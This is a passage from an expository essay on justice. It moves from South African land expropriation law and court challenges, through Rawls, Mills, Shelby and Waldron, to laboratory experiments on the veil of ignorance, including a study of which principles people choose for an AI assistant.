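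A recent judgment shows how much the clause can require. In 2015 the Western Cape government declared a former school in Sea Point, an expensive part of Cape Town, surplus and agreed to sell it, while campaigners wanted affordable housing there. The Constitutional Court ruled in July 2026 that the sale was unlawful, according to eNCA's *Tafelberg sale declared unlawful* (2026). Gumede, Hall and Subramany write in *What South Africa's Constitutional Court ruling on the Tafelberg property means* that the court confirmed that both the province and the city have a duty to provide equitable access to land.

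### The fight over nil compensation

In 2018 a parliamentary committee recommended amending section 25 to allow expropriation without compensation, as SAnews' *Report on land expropriation adopted* (2018) describes. The amendment needed 267 of the 400 votes in the National Assembly but received only 204 in December 2021. The Economic Freedom Fighters, a party to the left of the ANC, voted against it because they wanted the state to hold all land on the people's behalf.

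Parliament then passed an ordinary law, which President Cyril Ramaphosa signed in January 2025. Under section 12(3) of the Expropriation Act, it "may be just and equitable" to pay an owner nothing for land that the state takes in the public interest. The Act gives four examples:

- The owner is not using the land and mainly wants to profit as its price rises.
- A state body got the land for nothing and does not need it.
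- The owner has abandoned the land.
- The state has put at least as much money into the land as it is now worth.

Nothing on this list concerns how the owner's family got the land. A farm that the state cleared of its inhabitants in 1965 does not qualify if the owner farms it well, while a plot that a speculator bought fairly in 2020 might. The last example on the list could even affect black farmers who received land through reform, because the state often paid the whole price. According to its online newspaper, the Daily Friend, the Institute of Race Relations, a think tank that is challenging the Act, objects that the law would make these farmers second-class landowners. Defenders of the Act reply that a court would still have to look at each case and consider history among the circumstances.

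Section 12(4) is much closer to the old injustice. It allows nil compensation when labour tenants, who worked for a landowner in return for a place to live and farm, gain rights over the land they occupy. AfriForum, which campaigns mainly for Afrikaners, argues that the owners did pay for this labour by letting the tenants use the land under a contract. In reply, the Association for Rural Advancement quotes AfriForum's own papers, in which AfriForum accepts that black people "often had no option but to submit to labour tenancy" because racial laws kept them from getting land in any other way. The Association concludes that the tenants did not really consent to these contracts, and that owners who gained from them for generations should not also receive money from the state.

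The tenants, much like the poor in Locke's contract, accepted what the rich offered because they had no better choice. A parliament elected almost entirely by white voters had removed their alternatives, so the landowners had not made the offer in a neutral market. Even a theorist who thinks hard bargains should be enforced could therefore refuse to enforce this one.

AfriForum argues more broadly that section 25 has no category of expropriation without compensation (Nemakonde 2026, *Expropriation Act case*). The other side argues that "just and equitable" compensation could already be zero in an unusual case, so the Act only offers guidance. The Western Cape High Court heard the three challenges together from 3 to 7 August 2026 (Legal Resources Centre, *AFRA Defends the Constitutionality of the Expropriation Act in Landmark Court Challenge*). The Democratic Alliance, a party in the governing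 coalition, brought one of them. The public works minister, a member of that party who would have to administer the Act, took no side and told the court that he would accept its decision (Bandla 2026, *Macpherson quizzed about failure to file papers in Expropriation case*). Ramaphosa's lawyers suggested that the judges could remove problematic wording and keep the rest.

The court postponed the hearing to later in 2026 without making a ruling. The Act cannot take effect until the President sets a date, and Moonstone's *SCA's property rights ruling has lessons for new expropriation law* reported in June 2026 that he had not done so.

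### Mills: a theory for societies without this history

South Africa is a hard case for Rawls because he designed his principles for a just society in which almost everyone obeys just rules under reasonably favourable conditions. He called this approach ideal theory. Non-ideal theory deals with injustice, for example by asking when people may break unjust laws. Rawls thought ideal theory had to come first, since people need to know what justice is before they can repair injustice, but he agreed that the problems of non-ideal theory are "the pressing and urgent matters". In the *Restatement* he accepted that his theory did not cover the problems caused by existing racial discrimination. The philosopher H. P. P. Lötter applied Rawls's theory to South Africa in *Justice for an Unjust Society* (1993), while the country's negotiators were still meeting.

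The Jamaican-American philosopher Charles Mills thought Rawls worked in the wrong order. In *The Racial Contract* (1997) he argued that the real agreement behind modern Western societies was among white people, to rule and exploit others. Principles designed for a society without that history don't show how to end its effects. Suppose poker players discover that one of them has been cheating for fifty hands. Rules for a fair game cover how to deal the next hand, but not what to do about the chips the cheat already has. If the players only promise to play fairly from now on, he keeps what he stole and can use it to outbid everyone else.

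In *Contract and Domination* (2007), written with the political theorist Carole Pateman, Mills kept the veil of ignorance but changed what the parties know. They still do not know their own race, but they do know that their society has a history of racial domination and that they may belong to the group it harmed. He expected them to choose principles that require the society to dismantle racial privilege and compensate for it. This is the strongest form of the corrective claim, since it starts from the actual unequal distribution. It differs from the distribution-first claim because Mills's parties would not know what they themselves hold and so could not bargain for their own group.

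Rawls's theory has some room for history, since lawmakers know the facts about their own country, and South African legislators would know about the Natives Land Act of 1913. Mills argues that lawmakers also need a principle for dealing with past wrongs, which the parties in the original position have not given them.

### Shelby's reply

Tommie Shelby, a philosopher at Harvard, thinks Rawls's principles already cover much of what Mills wants. In "Race and Social Justice" (2004) he argued that the liberty principle rules out racial laws, and that fair equality of opportunity would require far more than a ban on discrimination. When a racial group is poor because earlier governments kept it from owning property, its children are born into poorer families. Giving them equal prospects would require breaking up much of the inherited advantage, even if every employer had stopped discriminating.

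Three invented South African families illustrate the limits of this reply. The Dlaminis lost a farm in 1960 and are poor. The Nkosis are equally poor, but their ancestors lost their land in 1880. The Mokoenas also lost a farm in 1960 but have since become rich in business. Fair equality of opportunity would treat the Dlamini and Nkosi children alike, giving both good schools and a fair start, partly by taxing the Mokoenas. A principle that makes up for past wrongs would return something to the Dlaminis and the Mokoenas, and perhaps to the Nkosis, because the state or its predecessors wronged all three.

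Section 25 contains both ideas. The duty to widen access to land would help the Dlaminis and the Nkosis because they have too little now, while the right to restitution would help the Dlaminis and the Mokoenas because of what happened to them. Shelby is right that the first idea would provide most of the remedy in a country where so many black families are poor. It would also help people who cannot prove what their ancestors lost. But the state could give the Mokoenas equal prospects without acknowledging that it had wronged them, and a family may want its farm back even if its children can become engineers.

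Mills replied in "Retrieving Rawls for Racial Justice?" (2013) that Shelby was using a principle outside the conditions it was made for. He argued that fair equality of opportunity describes what prospects should be in a just society, and that correcting a wrong is a different task from distributing opportunities fairly. Shelby accepted the distinction in his answer. He did not think Rawls's principles settle what a society owes for past injustice, but he wanted to add principles of repair to Rawls's theory rather than replace it. Their remaining disagreement is smaller than the titles of their articles suggest, and is partly about which principles should come first when money is short.

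Jeremy Waldron argued in "Superseding Historic Injustice" (1992) that a corrective claim to stolen land can weaken as circumstances change. In his example, one group unjustly seizes another's water hole. Then every other hole in the region dries up, and justice would now require the original owners to share theirs even if nobody had stolen it. Many farms in South Africa have new owners who paid the full price, and a growing population needs the food they produce. This weakens the case for simply restoring land ownership as it was in 1912. Waldron's argument has much less force against the claim of a woman who remembers her family being taken away by lorry in 1965.

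Parties behind Mills's veil would probably not have chosen the 1913 date, since any of them might turn out to be a Nkosi. They might have accepted a limit on returning particular farms, for the government's practical reasons, but they would have had reason to demand something in exchange, such as a fixed share of the budget for land reform. The real negotiators settled for a duty on the state to act "within its available resources", which left the pace to later governments. Current owners received enforceable protection at once, while land reform for the landless depended on money and political will. Rawls would see this as a case of threat advantage, because the people who already held the land could make a settlement much more dangerous to reach.

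Some South Africans believe that the ANC gave away too much, and others believe that any tougher demand would have restarted the fighting. Nobody can settle this disagreement, because it depends on what de Klerk's government, the generals and the farmers would have done if the ANC had refused. Applying Buchanan's theory requires such guesses, to work out which terms people could expect from a renegotiation. Mills's theory does not require them, but its parties do not face an opponent with an army.

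## Experiments in which people choose rules before and after knowing their place

In a laboratory, researchers can hide people's positions from them for an hour or so, let them choose rules for dividing money, and then tell them what they have. Nobody can rerun real negotiations, such as South Africa's, in this way. The philosopher R. M. Hare gave researchers a reason to try such experiments in 1973, when he complained that the people in Rawls's original position were copies of Rawls with a veil over their heads, so it was not surprising that they reached conclusions Rawls could accept.

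Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Eavey (1987), in *Laboratory Results on Rawls's Distributive Justice*, tested two predictions they took from *A Theory of Justice*: that people behind a veil of ignorance would agree unanimously on a principle, and that they would agree on the difference principle. Frohlich and Oppenheimer then extended the work to 98 sessions at universities in Manitoba, Maryland, Florida and Warsaw, which they describe in detail in *Choosing Justice* (1992).

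### Four income rules and groups of five

In each session, five students read about four rules for distributing income. The first makes the lowest income as high as possible, which is how the researchers presented the difference principle. The second makes the average income as high as possible. The third and fourth also maximize the average, but the third guarantees everyone a minimum income and the fourth limits the gap between the highest and lowest incomes. Groups that chose the third or fourth rule had to set the minimum or the limit. Groups could also propose their own rules.

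The students practised on a sample problem with four possible distributions of yearly household income. The table gives these incomes in thousands of dollars. The averages assume that the five income classes are equally large.

| Distribution | High | Medium high | Medium | Medium low | Low | Average | A rule that selects it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 27 | 24 | 13 | 12 | 21.6 | Highest average |
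| 2 | 28 | 22 | 20 | 17 | 13 | 20.0 | Highest average with a gap of at most 15 |
| 3 | 31 | 24 | 21 | 16 | 14 | 21.2 | Highest average with a minimum of 13 |
| 4 | 21 | 20 | 19 | 16 | 15 | 18.2 | Highest lowest income |

After passing a test on the rules, each student chose a rule alone in four situations like this one. Each time, the student then drew a slip from a bag. The slip assigned an income class and showed what the student would have earned under every other rule. The researchers paid $1 for every $10,000 of income.

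Each group then had to choose one rule for all five members, for higher stakes. The students did not know which distributions were available or how many there were, and they would again draw their classes at random. Groups talked for about 25 minutes on average and voted by secret ballot. If a group could not agree unanimously, the researchers would pick a distribution at random.

Of the 83 groups that needed unanimity to choose a rule, 76 reached it. The other seven were all in Poland, where the experimenters had mistakenly asked students to vote after five minutes and gave them no second chance. In all, 81 groups chose a rule, and 63 of them (78 percent) chose the highest average with a guaranteed minimum. Another 10 chose the highest average without conditions, and 7 limited the gap between top and bottom. Only one group chose the difference principle.

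Frohlich and Oppenheimer had expected something like this. They thought people would weigh several things, including the needs of the poor, rewards for work and incentives to produce. They also drew on Howe and Roemer's model of the original position as a game in which moderately cautious people settle on a guaranteed minimum.

The experimenters tried to make the difference principle more attractive. In some sessions they lowered the worst practice incomes and raised the best ones, so that students would worry more about the bottom. In others they credited each student with $40 and had the group choose a rule for dividing deductions from it, because people tend to react more strongly to losses than to gains. In one set of sessions they also removed every mention of justice, in case students were choosing what they thought the experimenters wanted to hear. Across all sessions, including these,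 only one group in 81 chose the difference principle.

The result might also reflect the kind of people who become students. The Polish and North American students differed in their economic hopes, their attitudes to risk and their reasons for taking part. Yet in the sessions run under the same basic conditions, all 14 North American groups and 9 of the 12 Polish groups that reached agreement chose a guaranteed minimum. The students differed more over its size. The average minimum was between about $10,300 and $11,300 at the three North American universities, just above the researchers' poverty line of $10,000, and about $19,700 in Warsaw.

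### Why the students wanted a minimum

The researchers recorded the discussions, which are more informative than the votes. One student wanted a society in which "everyone at least has the basic things" and did not much care what happened after that. Another feared that without a minimum there would be more crime, and that everyone would suffer the consequences. A third liked the idea of making the lowest income as high as possible until she asked why she should work really hard and then give the money to other people.

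Waldron had pointed out to Rawls that a society could set a minimum income at what people need for a decent life, without using the difference principle. The North American groups did roughly this. They thought about food, housing and schooling, chose a figure near the poverty line, and let income above it depend on effort and luck.

In the sample problem, a guaranteed minimum of $15,000 would select distribution 4, as the difference principle does. A vote for a guaranteed minimum therefore rejects Rawls's rule only to the extent that the minimum is lower than the society could afford.

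The students' veil was also much thinner than Rawls's, because they knew their own talents, families and plans. One argued from his expectation that he would be making "a hell of a lot of money" by the time he was over fifty. In some sessions the researchers made such knowledge less useful by replacing the random draw with paid work. They told the students that their pay would depend on a task, but not whether it would be physical, mathematical or verbal. After the vote, the students learned that they had to correct spelling mistakes in the dense prose of the sociologist Talcott Parsons. Four corrections earned $1 and fifteen earned $28, before the taxes that paid for the minimum. One student said he could probably earn good money in ordinary life but might earn nothing in the experiment, so he wanted a rule that would leave everyone with something.

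### Tax rates before and after people know their rank

The groups in *Choosing Justice* chose a rule before anyone knew their place. Seeing what that knowledge changes requires asking people both with and without it. Durante, Putterman and van der Weele (2013), in *Preferences for Redistribution and Perception of Fairness*, did this with 336 undergraduates at Brown University, in sessions of 21.

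Twenty of the people in each session would receive provisional payments from 11 cents to $100, averaging $19.80, in the same proportions as pre-tax incomes in the United States. Each student chose a tax rate, from 0 to 100 percent in steps of 10, and the proceeds would be divided equally. If collecting the tax wasted no money, a rate of 50 percent would leave the richest person with $59.90 and raise the poorest to just under $10. The computer picked one student at random and applied his or her rate.

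The researchers also varied the source of the initial distribution, which was a random draw, the average income of the area where a student's family had lived, a general knowledge quiz or the computer game Tetris. Every student chose a rate for each of these four sources in two or three different situations.

The students first chose tax rates as outsiders whose own pay the redistribution would not affect. The average rate was 49.3 percent for incomes from a random draw, 45.1 percent for incomes based on family background, 37.7 percent for Tetris and 37.3 percent for the quiz. In 12 of the 16 sessions a higher tax reduced the chooser's own pay, but students in those sessions still gave up $2.25 on average, about a tenth of what they expected to earn, to reduce inequality among other people. The students also chose lower rates when a quarter of the revenue would be lost in collection, although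 this did not affect their own pay.

The difference between luck and the quiz supports part of Nozick's complaint that people behind the veil of ignorance can compare only end results. The possible incomes were the same in all four cases, but impartial students treated them differently depending on how people came by them. Even so, the students would have taken more than a third of earned incomes on average.

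In the second situation, the students knew they would be among the people taxed but had not yet taken the quiz or played Tetris. For the random draw, they now chose a tax rate about 5 percentage points higher than they had as outsiders, probably as insurance against a bad draw. In the other cases, people could guess how they would do, so the veil of ignorance was thin. Those who expected to finish first or second chose an average rate of 3.3 percent, while those who expected to be among the last three chose 76.4 percent. Many guessed badly, and about half were too optimistic. This result shows why Rawls hides people's talents from them as well as their final positions. People who know their talents, or think they do, can already choose rules that favour themselves.

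In 7 of the sessions the students then learned their rank in each case and could choose again. The top ten chose an average rate of 20.7 percent and the bottom ten chose 83.1 percent. Whether people had earned their incomes no longer systematically affected the students' choices, although they had cared about it as outsiders. Some concern for others remained, since almost a third of those who would have gained most from having no tax chose one anyway. Students who had favoured high taxes as outsiders also tended to choose somewhat higher ones after learning their rank.

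The researchers fitted a model to all these choices and estimated that the average student gave about 81 percent of the weight to their own income, 15 percent to the riskiness of that income, 3 percent to the lowest income in the group and 1 percent to the group's total income. When luck or family background had determined the incomes, the weight on the lowest income rose to 10 percent and the weight on the student's own income fell to 73 percent.

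Everyone chose first as an outsider, which may have affected their later choices. Some people may have wanted to look consistent, while others may have felt free to be selfish after showing some generosity. Taxes also could not discourage anyone from working, because earlier effort or luck had already determined people's incomes.

### Agreement among people who know their positions

In the experiment by Durante and colleagues, each student chose alone, so the gap between 20.7 and 83.1 percent does not show that the rich and poor students could not have agreed. Someone who thinks fair rules can be set only after the initial distribution is given could argue that bargaining would have led them to agree, as it did the parties in South Africa.

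In *The role of information in choices over income distributions*, Herne and Suojanen (2004) ran an experiment with two treatments, one with a veil of ignorance and one without. They tested whether the veil leads people to make the lowest income as high as possible, and whether people who know their positions would make the same choice if they had equal bargaining power and each could veto any proposal.

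The second hypothesis has some logic behind it. Suppose that five people know which class they will occupy in the sample problem and receive nothing unless they all agree. The person in the lowest class can then refuse distribution 1 without losing more than anybody else would. Rawls might accept their agreement as reasonably fair, since he objected to threat advantage and nobody here has much of it. But the five have an equal veto only because the experimenters gave them one. Locke's landowner lost little when talks failed, while his neighbours lost most of what they could have had. Even if equal bargainers who know their positions always chose Rawls's rule, that would not show that unequal bargainers would.

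Unequal power seems to change what people think they should get. In *Social Position and Distributive Justice*, Swope, Cadigan and colleagues used a dictator game, in which one person decides how to divide a sum of money with another. They varied how much each person started with and how much control each had over the final division. People with more of these unearned advantages expected a larger share. This fits Rawls's reason for keeping such advantages out of the choice of principles.

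### The Swap Game

Acceptance of rules is poor evidence that they are fair if people approve of whatever rules made them win. This is a problem for Buchanan, who would ask only whether people accept the rules. In *It's not just how the game is played*, Molina, Bucca and Macy (2019) used a card game to test whether people approve of rules because they won under them.

Two players play seven rounds of a card game that involves almost no skill. Each gets nine cards per round, and the first to get rid of them wins the round. Before the next deal, the players exchange one or two cards. Under one version of the rules, the previous winner trades his weakest cards for the loser's strongest, so an early lead tends to grow. Another version reverses this trade, which helps the player who has just lost. In a third, the exchange is random.

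TheScienceBreaker's *It's not just how the game is played*, a summary of the study for general readers, reports that the researchers recruited about 1,000 people through Amazon's online marketplace for small jobs. They randomly assigned each player to a version of the game, paid everyone $2.50 and gave the winner another $5. Afterwards they asked whether the result was fair and whether it came mostly from luck, skill or the rules.

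Winners were generally more likely than losers to call the result fair and attribute it to talent, even when the rules clearly favoured the winners. According to the Associated Press' *Winners Overlook Rigged Games' Lack of Fairness, Study Finds* (2019), 60 percent of winners thought the game was fair, compared with 30 percent of losers, although the researchers had shown the players how the exchange worked.

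The difference was largest when the players exchanged cards at random, and shrank as the exchanges had more influence on the result. When the winners received two good cards instead of one, many fewer of them thought the game was fair. Molina named this the Warren Buffett effect, after the billionaire who has called for higher taxes on the rich. Winners can therefore recognise an unfair game, but they need stronger evidence than losers do.

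The players were younger, whiter and richer than Americans in general, and the prize was only $5. The researchers warn against applying the results directly to real inequality, but they suspect that the bias may be stronger in ordinary life, where advantages are harder to see than two good cards. For example, a child whose parents paid for tutors may never learn how much the tutors contributed to a good exam result.

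Kandul and Nikolaychuk (2023) report a similar result in *I win it's fair, you win it's not*. They chose who would divide the money by a procedure that seemed to depend on what the participants did but was completely random. Whether people thought the procedure was legitimate depended partly on how it had turned out for them.

Long-standing advantages may have a similar effect. Barr, Burns and colleagues (2011) ran a four-person dictator game in Oxford and Cape Town. In both cities, relatively well-off people gave more to players who had started with more money when it was earned than when it was assigned at random. Relatively poor people did not make this distinction. They might doubt that earnings reflect merit, or they might care more about need, and the experiment does not show which. Either way, negotiators who know their own class may disagree about what counts as a reason for a larger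 share, as well as about how much each side should get.

These findings suggest that rules are not necessarily fair just because people who know their positions approve of them. Such people may still be able to judge fairly.

### Choosing a principle for an AI assistant

Rawls's argument also requires people to keep to their choice after the veil lifts. Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, which reports five online studies with 2,508 participants. The researchers excluded those who failed a comprehension test, leaving 2,101.

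Each participant joined a group of four that harvested trees for a small bonus. The four fields ranged from sparse to dense, and an AI assistant could add to the harvest. The participant chose between two principles for the assistant: helping the players who were worst off at the start, or collecting as many trees as possible, which meant helping those with the densest fields. In one condition, participants chose behind a veil of ignorance, before learning which field they had, and in the other they chose after learning it.

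People behind the veil were more likely to choose the principle of helping the worst off. In the second study, which had 890 participants, their odds of choosing it were 2.6 times those of people who knew their place. For example, if half of the people who knew their place had chosen it, about 72 percent of those behind the veil would have. The odds ratio was 9.3 in the smaller first study, 2.2 in a version where people steered a figure around a virtual field, and 4.5 in a version that told participants their fellow players were computer programs, as they were in every study.

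In the fifth study, the researchers showed the expected harvests but replaced the descriptions of the principles with the labels "Principle A" and "Principle B". The veil no longer made a statistically significant difference. The study had only 235 participants, so it may have missed a modest effect. Much of the veil's effect in the earlier studies may also have come from the phrase "the players who are most disadvantaged", which invites more sympathy than "as many trees as possible".

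The participants then imagined another round in a different field and chose again, knowing what their position would be. In the second study, 66 percent of those who had chosen help for the worst off behind the veil kept to it when the other principle would now have benefited them, compared with 30 percent of those who had made the same choice knowing their position. The veil made no such difference to those who had first chosen the largest harvest. When the other principle would now have benefited them, 29 percent of those who had chosen behind the veil kept to their choice, compared with 33 percent of those who had known their position.

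This is some evidence for Rawls's view that people can keep to the rules they choose behind a veil of ignorance. But the second round was imaginary, so nobody lost money by being consistent, and a third of the people still switched. The losers Rawls worried about would have to keep their agreement for life and bear real losses.

Weidinger and colleagues also asked participants to explain their choices. In the first study, whether someone mentioned fairness explained 51 percent of the variation in choices behind the veil, while attitudes to risk explained only 6.5 percent. This comparison probably exaggerates the role of fairness, because participants gave their reasons after choosing and seeing the result, and someone who has just decided to help the disadvantaged will naturally say that it seemed fair.

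The veil can also favour a different principle. *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning favors the greater good* (2019), by Karen Huang, Joshua Greene and Max Bazerman, reports that people were more willing to save the larger number in moral dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one person to save several, after considering them as if they had an equal chance of being anyone involved. Someone with equal chances of being any of six people, five of whom can be saved by the death of the sixth, has a five in six chance of surviving if the sixth dies and a one in six chance otherwise. This is Harsanyi's calculation, and because each person either lives or dies, a more cautious person has no middle position to prefer. With incomes, the bottom position can be improved in ways that lower the average, so caution and concern for the poor can both affect the choice. The veil alone therefore does not settle which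 principle people choose.

### What a lottery over small sums can test

Few experiments have found much support for the difference principle itself. In one by Hannah Schildberg-Hörisch (2010), 13.7 percent of subjects behaved as it requires, and in another by Traub and colleagues (2005), 9 percent did. Followers of Rawls can reasonably question what these results imply.

In Frohlich and Oppenheimer's sample problem, distribution 1 pays the unluckiest student $1.20 and distribution 4 pays $1.50, so a student who chooses distribution 1 for a chance of $3.20 gives up only 30 cents of guaranteed pay. Two of Rawls's conditions for using maximin fail here, because the student can easily accept the worst outcome and would like more than the guaranteed amount. The group stage paid more, but even losing $40 is minor compared with a lifetime in poverty. People who reject maximin in the laboratory might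 therefore use it if they were choosing a whole life.

Small stakes can also mislead in the other direction, since a person may vote to help the worst off because it costs them little. Weidinger and colleagues offered a harvesting bonus of at most £1.50, so choosing the kinder principle could not cost anyone much. The experiments are better evidence of which considerations people find relevant than of how much they would give up for them.

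The veil in most of these studies also resembles Harsanyi's more than Rawls's, because people who draw one of four fields or twenty incomes know their chances, while Rawls's parties do not. The groups in *Choosing Justice* were closer to Rawls's parties, because they did not know which distributions they might face. Newer designs hide information in other ways. In *A matter of principle or a matter of money?* (2026), participants earned three kinds of tokens, one by luck, one by effort and one by talent. Each token could be worth anything from 1 to 6 cents, and people judged distributions before and after learning the values. Until then, a person with many effort tokens could not tell how much a rule that rewarded effort would pay.

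When a lottery decides people's places, their choice of rules could reflect their attitude to risk, concern for others, or both. Schildberg-Hörisch separated these motives by having some people choose for themselves alone and others choose for a group. Weidinger and colleagues report that people behind the veil in this experiment gave more priority to the worst position when the choice affected others too. The veil therefore seems to bring out some concern for other people as well as caution.

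No laboratory experiment has tested the part of the argument that Rawls considered strongest. The rules in these experiments all concern income or harvests, and nobody could lose the right to vote or practise a religion, so the results do not bear on his comparison between the two principles and average utility. They do bear on his second comparison, between the difference principle and a guaranteed minimum when everyone already has equal liberties. There he relied on an idea of reciprocity that he hoped citizens would share, but about three-quarters of the student groups preferred the guaranteed minimum. The small stakes are a weaker reason to discount this result, because he did not rely on maximin in that comparison.

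Rawls could answer that citizens would come to value the difference principle after growing up under it, which an hour in a laboratory cannot reproduce. *Institutional Preferences in the Laboratory* (2025) makes a related criticism of earlier experiments by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who asked people about invented societies but never had them live under the systems they said they preferred. The students who corrected Parsons's spelling did work and pay taxes under a rule, but only for three short periods.

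Frohlich and Oppenheimer also concluded from their votes that a principle has a claim to be a valid principle of justice if people agree on it unanimously under conditions close to impartiality. Rawls would not have gone that far. For him, the parties' agreement matters because of the reasons that lead to it, and the veil admits only certain reasons. Several students gave reasons it would exclude. One told his group that people who study more and contribute more should have higher incomes: "That's justice! Welfare is not justice." Nobody in the original position can appeal to desert, because what people deserve depends on rules that the parties have not yet chosen. Most students had never heard this argument, and a vote cannot show whether it would have changed their minds. Rawls did not want to dismiss opinions like this student's either. He tested his principles against people's considered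 judgments, so he had to explain or correct a belief that so many people still hold after discussing it with others.
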